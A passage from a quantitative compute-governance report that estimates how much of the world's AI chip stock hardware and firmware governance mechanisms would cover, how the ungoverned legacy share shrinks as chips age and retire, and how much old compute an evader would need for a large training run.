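Under the firmware mechanism, a covered chip averages 0.90 H100-equivalents and an uncovered one 0.69. The ratio r is therefore 0.76 for performance, and it is 0.94 for memory. Huawei's 910C and the smuggled H100s are fairly typical of this stock, which also contains millions of small TPUs, so the covered share is similar whichever denominator is used.

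High coverage also brings the results closer together, because fewer chips are left uncovered. The formula can separate this effect from that of similarity between covered and uncovered chips. If the firmware mechanism left out chips as weak as those outside the Blackwell mechanism, with r at 0.25, the gap between its shares by count and by performance would be 7.5 points instead of 2.3. If the Blackwell mechanism still covered 12.9% of chips but had an r of 0.76, its gap would shrink from 24 points to about 3. Similarity therefore matters more than the level of coverage in this comparison.

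The same pattern appears with actual chips if a mechanism is present only in H100s and H200s. It would cover 21.8% of the stock by count, 22.4% by memory and 24.8% by performance. These results are within 3 points of one another even though coverage is low. The uncovered chips vary widely, from the TPU v4i to the B300, but on average they resemble an H100. If only large groups count, coverage would be zero because H100s and H200s mostly sit in eight-chip servers, and the results would no longer agree.

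### Changing the assumptions

Measured by 8-bit performance, coverage is 36.9% for the Blackwell mechanism and 91.9% for the firmware mechanism. Each test below changes one choice from this baseline, except for one that combines gaming GPUs with a plain chip count.

The count depends on the number format. At 4 bits, a B300 counts as 3.8 H100s by total processing performance (TPP), while the B200's weight stays the same. This raises the B300s' total from 2.37 to 3.56 million H100-equivalents and Blackwell coverage to 41%.

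The result changes much more if the calculation ignores bit length and uses each chip's fastest rate. A B200 in a rack then counts as about 5.1 H100s and a B300 as 7.6, because the H100 has no 4-bit mode and must run 4-bit models at its 8-bit speed. Blackwell coverage becomes 58%. This method is a reasonable measure of capacity to run 4-bit models, but a poor measure of capacity to train at 8 bits. Epoch AI's view that the format seldom matters holds for most chips when they are compared by TPP, but not when only newer chips are credited with the shorter format.

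**Gaming GPUs.** Including gaming GPUs, at the middle estimate of 193 million, adds 5.8 million H100-equivalents to the stock. Blackwell coverage then falls to 28% by performance and 1.2% by count, and firmware coverage falls to 69% by performance and 8% by count. An HBM count would not change, because gaming cards have no HBM.

**Training compute only.** The five large US developers used an estimated 3.39 million H100-equivalents for research and training at the end of 2025. The firmware mechanism could reach all of that compute, assuming none of it ran on smuggled chips.

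The Blackwell share depends on each developer's mix of chips, which has to be estimated. OpenAI averaged 890 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 690 for H100s alone and 1,210 for Blackwells alone, which implies that Blackwells supplied around 52% of its compute. SpaceXAI's share would be about 68% if the 200,000 Hopper chips at Colossus 1 were its only older ones. Nvidia's sales, excluding its models for China, suggest 58% for Meta. Google DeepMind and Anthropic relied mainly on TPUs and Trainium, so a rough calculation can treat their Blackwell share as zero.

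If research used the same mix of chips as everything else, Blackwell coverage of training compute would be 28%. If OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI assigned their Blackwells to research first, it would be 50%. If they assigned their older chips first, it would be 7%. Developers don't publish how they divide their chips between research and other uses, so the training-only test has by far the least certain result.

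For most chips, Epoch AI's database gives a 90% interval for each quarter's unit count. Taking the low end for every Blackwell and the high end for every other chip gives a share of 29% by performance, and the reverse gives 46%. The data has no intervals for Amazon's and Cambricon's chips, so their counts stay fixed. Both results are far less likely than the 90% intervals suggest, because dozens of estimates would have to be wrong in the directions chosen here. A more realistic test is to replace the estimates with Nvidia's own figures of 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells, which gives 42% by performance and 15% by count.

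Epoch AI estimates that between 294,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents have been smuggled, which would put firmware coverage between 87% and 94%. Smuggling does not affect Blackwell coverage as defined, because every Blackwell chip has the mechanism, wherever the chip is.

The table ranks the changes by how far each can move Blackwell coverage from 36.9%. Uncovered amounts are in millions of H100-equivalents at 8 bits and include only chips in the denominator.

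| Change | Blackwell coverage | Uncovered | Firmware coverage | Uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 11.0 | 91.9% | 1.4 |
| Count chips equally and add gaming GPUs | 0.7–2.1% | 13.6–29.0 | 5–14% | 4.0–19.4 |
| Count only training compute | 7–50% | 1.7–3.2 | 100% | 0 |
| Count AI chips equally | 13% | 11.0 | 90% | 1.4 |
| Count only large scale-up groups | 59% | 4.5 | 95% | 0.5 |
| Use each chip's fastest rate, including 4-bit | 58% | 11.0 | 95% | 1.4 |
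| Add gaming GPUs by performance | 18–32% | 13.6–29.0 | 45–80% | 4.0–19.4 |
| Move unit counts within their intervals | 29–46% | 8.8–13.5 | 89–94% | 1.3–1.6 |
| Count HBM | 31% | 11.0 | 90% | 1.4 |
| Use TPP at 4 bits | 41% | 11.0 | 92% | 1.4 |
| Change the smuggling estimate | 36.9% | 11.0 | 87–94% | 1.0–2.3 |

The assumptions rank differently for the firmware mechanism. Including gaming GPUs changes coverage most by a wide margin, even when they are weighted by performance, because they add millions of H100-equivalents to a small uncovered remainder. Restricting the denominator to training compute has the next largest effect, followed by the smuggling estimate. Counting chips equally changes firmware coverage by only about 2 points, compared with 24 for Blackwell coverage. The ranking therefore has to be redone for each mechanism and stock.

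For both mechanisms, the choice of what to count can affect the coverage share more than errors in the data. The two largest corrections in Epoch AI's changelog each changed one company's total drastically but moved Blackwell coverage by less than 2 points. Without the upward revision of TPU performance, coverage would be 38.7%, and without the cut in the number of Trainium2s, it would be 35.4%.

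The absolute amount of uncovered compute is more stable than the percentage when only the weighting changes. The Blackwell mechanism leaves 11.0 million H100-equivalents uncovered whether an analyst counts chips, memory or operations. However, that figure depends on the conversion to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI cautions that one chip's H100-equivalent may be more or less useful than another's, and considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limiting factor. For running models, the same remainder could reasonably be stated as 1.3 billion gigabytes of memory.

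The share covered also depends on the date of the count. Of the nearly 3 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia sold in the fourth quarter of 2025, only 722,000 are in the stock used above. If the rest had the same mix of models, adding them and the missing sales from Google and AMD puts Blackwell coverage at the end of the year at about 42% by performance and 16% by count. The uncovered amount also grows, from 11.0 to 11.9 million H100-equivalents, because Google and AMD kept selling chips without the mechanism.

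## How the ungoverned share changes as chips age

When a mechanism that needs new silicon enters production, all existing chips are legacy chips that lack it. Their share of the total then falls as new chips come to outnumber them and as owners eventually retire them. The first effect is much larger as long as the total stock grows at roughly its recent pace.

### The turnover formula

Set the starting stock to 1 and suppose that it grows by a factor g each year. After t years it is g^t, of which 1 is legacy and g^t − 1 is new. If a share c of the new compute carries the mechanism, the ungoverned part is 1 + (1 − c)(g^t − 1). Dividing by g^t gives

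ungoverned share = g^(−t) + (1 − c)(1 − g^(−t))

The first term is the legacy stock, and the second is new compute without the mechanism. In this version, no chips retire and nobody retrofits old ones. A firmware update that covered half of the legacy stock would halve the first term.

Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly sales since 2022 and found growth of 3.3 times a year in H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. At that rate, the stock grows about 36-fold in three years. If every new chip carries the mechanism, the ungoverned share after three years is 1 ÷ 36, or about 3%. If 95% of new compute carries it, the share is 0.028 + 0.05 × 0.972, or about 8%.

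The ungoverned share can never fall below 1 − c, where c is the share of new computing performance that has the mechanism. If c is 95% and the total stock grows 3.3 times a year, new chips without the mechanism outweigh the legacy stock after about two and a half years. Blackwell chips supplied half of the world's AI computing performance by mid-2026. Roughly 26 million of the world's 31 million H100-equivalents dated from the fourth quarter of 2024 or later, when Blackwell sales began. A mechanism in every Blackwell chip would therefore have had an average c of about 60% over that period. If that continued, the ungoverned share would level off near 40%.

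A growth rate of 3.3 times is probably too high for a forecast, because the fit behind it includes the 2023 surge, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold. Epoch AI estimates that those additions have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect the wait for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

g is the growth of the stock of compute, not of sales. The two match only after sales have grown steadily for some years. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold. In the year to mid-2026 the stock grew 2.6-fold, which is the best current value for g.

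| Yearly growth of the stock | c | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 (performance, trend since 2022) | 100% | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| 3.3 | 95% | 34% | 14% | 8% |
| 2.6 (performance, latest year) | 100% | 38% | 15% | 6% |
| 2.6 | 95% | 42% | 19% | 10% |
| 1.6 (number of chips) | 100% | 63% | 39% | 24% |
| 1.6 | 95% | 64% | 42% | 28% |

### A test on Nvidia's older chips

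Nvidia's chips have gone through a turnover of this kind before. Epoch AI tracks their computing power by generation and finds that the total has grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year since 2019. Ampere, the A100's generation, first appears in the data in the second quarter of 2020. If Nvidia had built a governance mechanism into Ampere and every later generation, the legacy stock would have consisted almost entirely of Volta, the generation before Ampere.

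| Date | Legacy share by the formula | Actual legacy share |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2021 | 43% | 51% |
| Second quarter of 2022 | 19% | 20% |
| Second quarter of 2023 | 8% | 9% |

The formula works well after two years but underestimates the ungoverned share after one. Nvidia kept selling Volta chips after Ampere arrived, and the combined performance of all Volta chips sold rose by about 40% over the following year. A mechanism that starts with a new chip model will lag in the same way, but one that applies to every chip sold after a certain date would avoid this.

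### Turnover by number of chips

The number of chips grows far more slowly than their performance. Nvidia had sold about 10.4 million AI chips by the end of 2025, if we fill in the partial fourth quarter in Epoch AI's database using Epoch's later spending data. The 5.9 million expected for 2026 would bring the total to 16.3 million, about 1.6 times the 2025 total. At that rate, legacy chips would still make up a quarter of all chips after three years, and their share would take almost five years to fall below 10%.

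Even this is optimistic, because the stock can keep growing 1.6-fold only if sales do too. Nvidia sold about 4.5 million AI chips in 2025, and the 2026 estimate of 5.9 million is only 1.3 times as many. If sales kept growing at that rate, 30% of Nvidia's chips would be legacy after three years. If sales stayed at 5.9 million a year, 37% would be.

In the January 2026 edition of the database, sales of all designers' chips stayed between 2.4 and 2.7 million a quarter from late 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, while the performance of the chips sold roughly doubled. But figures for single quarters can mislead. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000. The January 2026 database gives almost the same number for the third quarter of 2025.

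Stronger chips explain the gap between the two growth rates. Epoch AI estimates that average performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. Adjusted for inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, but it is about 200 times as powerful.

A register or inspection program must therefore deal with old chips for much longer than you would expect from the performance figures. The inspector's workload depends on the 24% rather than the 6%, which reflects the compute at stake.

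### How long chips last

Retirement enters the formula through s, the fraction of the legacy stock still in existence after t years:

ungoverned share = (s + (1 − c)(g^t − 1)) ÷ (s + g^t − 1)

Here g is the growth in cumulative sales, and all the new chips are assumed to survive. In practice some of them would fail too, which would push the share up slightly.

Evidence on s is poor. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, puts the failure rate of GPUs at about 9% a year in *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025), compared with roughly 5% for ordinary processors. If nobody repaired the failed chips, 75% would remain after three years and 62% after five. With growth of 2.6 times a year and c at 100%, these losses would lower the ungoverned share after three years from 5.7% to 4.3% of compute, or from 24% to 20% of the number of chips.

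Tom's Hardware relayed a much shorter estimate, attributed to an Alphabet specialist whose identity it could not confirm, that a busy data-center GPU lasts one to two years, or three at most. This is hard to reconcile with large operators' public statements, several of which Goedecke collects. Google says it has eight-year-old TPUs running at full utilization, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. An anonymous commenter reported that a university cluster had lasted six years with under 20% of its GPUs failing, or less than 4% a year.

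CoreWeave plans to keep renting out A100s through 2029, about nine years after their launch, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100 Could Remain in Active AI Use Through 2029*. Companies that own many chips have an interest in describing them as durable. But customers can still rent A100s easily, as Goedecke notes, which would be odd if most of the chips had failed within three years.

Many of the shorter estimates describe how long chips keep their economic value rather than how long they physically last. *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) cites a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates who thinks the hardware can be worthless in as little as three years. Tim DeStefano, a Georgetown researcher, estimates an economic life of three to five years and a physical life of five to ten. Experts interviewed for CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar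 AI buildout* (2025) thought a chip could train large language models for 18 months to three years, then do lighter work for several more years.

A chip's physical life matters more for governance. An owner short of electricity has a good reason to replace A100s. Each is rated at 400 watts and has about a third of an H100's performance, so matching one H100 takes about 1,270 watts of A100s, compared with 700 for the H100 itself and about 475 for a B200. But an A100 that is no longer worth its power to Amazon still works, and its falling price makes it easier for someone else to buy. It stays in the ungoverned stock until it is scrapped.

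Epoch AI assumes that a chip typically lasts three to six years. How fast the legacy stock shrinks also depends on how old the chips are when the mechanism starts, and most are very new. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 13.4 million were sold that year, 5.1 million in 2024, and only 1.5 million earlier. The table shows how much of this stock would remain if every chip sold from January 2026 had a mechanism and each older chip lasted exactly the stated time.

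| End of year | Three-year life, millions of H100e | Four-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 18.5 | 19.7 | 20.0 |
| 2027 | 13.4 | 18.5 | 20.0 |
| 2028 | 0 | 13.4 | 19.7 |
| 2029 | 0 | 0 | 18.5 |
| 2030 | 0 | 0 | 13.4 |
| 2031 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Real chips would not all stop running on schedule, so the decline would be smoother and have a long tail. Retirement removes little of the stock in the first year under any of these assumptions. After that, the amount left depends heavily on how long chips last, and at the end of 2028 it ranges from nothing to almost the whole stock.

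Epoch AI leaves retirements out of its sales data on the grounds that they have little effect on the total. This is reasonable when recent sales dominate the total, but it doesn't justify ignoring retirements when measuring the legacy stock, which has no new sales.

### The amount left behind

The legacy share in the formula falls even though the legacy stock hardly changes at first. If the world's compute grows 2.6 times a year, a legacy stock of 20 million H100-equivalents makes up 38% of the total after one year and 6% after three, even if none of it is retired. If 5% of new compute also lacks the mechanism, the amount of ungoverned compute rises while its share falls.

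| Years after the start | Share, c = 100% | Amount, millions of H100e | Share, c = 95% | Amount, millions of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| 1 | 38% | 20 | 42% | 22 |
| 2 | 15% | 20 | 19% | 26 |
| 3 | 6% | 20 | 10% | 37 |

At 40% of the H100's rated 16-bit speed, a legacy stock of 20 million H100-equivalents would perform

20 million × 990 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10^28 operations

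in 90 days. Training at 8 bits could roughly double that. Grok 4, the largest run with a published estimate, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The whole legacy stock could do about 120 runs of that size in the same 90 days, so one run would need about 0.8% of it, or 162,000 H100-equivalents. At 30% utilization, which is more typical of the runs described earlier, it would need 1.1%.

An evader willing to wait could use fewer. About 40,000 H100-equivalents would finish the same run in a year at 40% utilization.

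Nobody could bring all 20 million H100-equivalents together. The five US companies that owned 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025 are unlikely to carry out secret training runs against their own government's wishes. The other 29% is 5.8 million H100-equivalents. One run needs 162,000, so that would be enough for about 36 runs at once if it were all in suitable clusters, but much of it is not. Even Epoch AI's low estimate of the compute smuggled into China through 2025 is well above the amount needed for one run.

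The starting date affects the amount of ungoverned compute more than most details of the mechanism do. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, a mechanism that starts at the end of 2026 leaves 52 million H100-equivalents ungoverned, and one that starts a year later leaves 135 million. The ungoverned share falls along the same curve in all three cases, so someone who looked only at that share three years after the start would not notice the delay.

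### A rising frontier or a fixed capability

Whether 162,000 old H100-equivalents still matter in 2028 depends on what the mechanism is meant to prevent. If the aim is to stop an evader from matching the most capable models at that time, old chips lose relevance quickly. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold for the yearly growth in frontier training compute. Three more years of fivefold growth would take a training run from 5 × 10^26 operations, which the entire legacy stock could perform in 90 days, to about 6 × 10^28.

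Sites that hold old chips also become smaller relative to the largest sites. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In June 2025, the largest had about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If growth continues at that rate, a site of that size would be about one thirty-fifth the size of the largest in June 2028.

The fivefold annual growth in frontier runs may not last. It has outpaced growth in the world's compute stock partly because the leading laboratories have taken a larger share of that stock, and Epoch AI expects that they won't be able to keep doing so for more than a few years. If frontier runs grew only as fast as the stock, at 2.6 times a year, a single run would need about 14% of the legacy stock after three years instead of all of it.

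The other yardstick is a fixed capability, such as the ability to help design a dangerous pathogen. If a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations had that ability, later models could match it with less compute as algorithms improved. The same old chips could therefore produce more such models every year.

How quickly it falls is uncertain. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Some of that drop comes from cheaper hardware, which doesn't improve chips already in use. Removing the 1.5-fold yearly gain in hardware performance per dollar leaves a drop of between 6-fold and 600-fold a year. This remainder reflects smaller models and better software, but also price cuts unrelated to efficiency, so the low end is the safer estimate.

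These figures measure the cost of using a model, not of training it. Epoch AI argues that inference and training efficiency are both improving fast enough for smaller, cheaper models to catch up quickly with today's frontier. The yearly rate for training is harder to estimate because it depends on the capability chosen and the scale of the run. The next table therefore uses assumed yearly rates of 2, 3 and 10 to show how many H100s a 90-day run would need at 40% utilization.

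| Years from now | Frontier run, growing 5 times a year | Frontier run, growing 2.6 times | Fixed capability, needing half as much each year | A third as much | A tenth as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 162,000 | 162,000 | 162,000 | 162,000 | 162,000 |
| 1 | 812,000 | 422,000 | 81,000 | 54,000 | 16,000 |
| 2 | 4.1 million | 1.1 million | 41,000 | 18,000 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 20 million | 2.9 million | 20,000 | 6,000 | 160 |

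The two yardsticks diverge so fast that uncertainty about the exact rates hardly affects which way each one moves. On the fixed yardstick, the old stock gains as long as efficiency improves faster than chips fail. At Bader's failure rate of 9% a year, efficiency needs to improve by only about 10% a year.

Old chips might not get the full benefit. An A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode and an H100 has no 4-bit mode, so neither would gain speed from methods that rely on the format it lacks. Other methods may work best on large scale-up groups. These limits matter less for the 2025 legacy stock, because two thirds of it was less than a year old and a large part of that was Blackwell.

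New chips also appear to be improving faster than their arithmetic ratings. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by Epoch AI's index of inference performance, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At the faster rate, the legacy share would fall to 22% after one year instead of 38%. This supports the case for discounting old chips in a competition to deploy the most agents, but it is less relevant to whether someone could train one dangerous model.

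An evader may not need to train anything if a suitable model is free to download. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model trailed the leading closed models in cyber capabilities by about six to seven months. For capabilities that spread this way, evaders are limited by the legacy stock's capacity to run models, and a chip's memory may matter more for this than its arithmetic speed.

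The fixed yardstick is better for judging whether a particular kind of misuse remains possible, and the rising one is better for judging whether an evader could overtake compliant developers. Defenses may also improve, so a capability that is dangerous in 2026 could be less dangerous by 2029, which would weaken the case for the fixed yardstick. Whether this happens depends on the capability rather than on the chips.

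### Slower growth and faster ungoverned production

The ungoverned share falls quickly only if the stock grows rapidly. If growth varies from year to year, the legacy share is 1 divided by the product of the yearly growth factors. For example, growth of 2.6, 2.0 and 1.5 times in successive years would multiply the stock by 7.8, so legacy chips would make up 13% of it, compared with 6% if growth stayed at 2.6 times a year.

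A slowdown is plausible because spending can't keep rising at its recent rate forever. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that capital spending on AI would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year, almost 1% of world output. Suppose the stock grows from 20 to 52 million H100-equivalents in the first year and yearly spending then stays flat. The legacy share after three years would be 12% if performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, and 17% if it stopped improving after the first year.

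A slowdown would also give owners more reason to keep old chips running, because fewer new ones would be available, so s would fall more slowly as well. The two effects would reinforce each other, so a projection that varies only one would understate how long the legacy stock stays important.

The formula's other weakness is that it treats c as constant, which is correct only if governed and ungoverned production grow at the same rate. Suppose 5% of new compute lacks the mechanism in the first year, governed output grows 2.5-fold a year and ungoverned output grows fourfold. The share of new compute without the mechanism would then rise to about 8% in the second year and 12% in the third.

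| Years after the start | Ungoverned share, both growing 2.5 times | Ungoverned share, ungoverned output growing 4 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 42% |
| 2 | 19% | 21% |
| 3 | 11% | 15% |
| 4 | 7% | 17% |
| 5 | 6% | 22% |

In the last column, the ungoverned share falls for three years and then climbs. The coming rise is hard to see in the early figures because the shrinking weight of the legacy stock masks the growth of ungoverned production. Reporting the ungoverned share of each year's new chips separately would reveal that growth. In this example, the share among new chips rises from 5% in the first year to 8% in the second and 12% in the third, while the overall share is still falling.

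Fourfold growth is an illustration, not a forecast. Huawei is the largest source of compute outside a US-led mechanism. Its output roughly tripled in 2025 but is set to grow only about 1.7-fold in 2026, more slowly than the world total. However, Epoch AI forecasts that Ascends with Chinese-made memory will gain on Nvidia, with the gap in arithmetic output halving between 2026 and 2028. That would require their output to grow about 1.4 times as fast as Nvidia's each year, compared with 1.6 times in the table.
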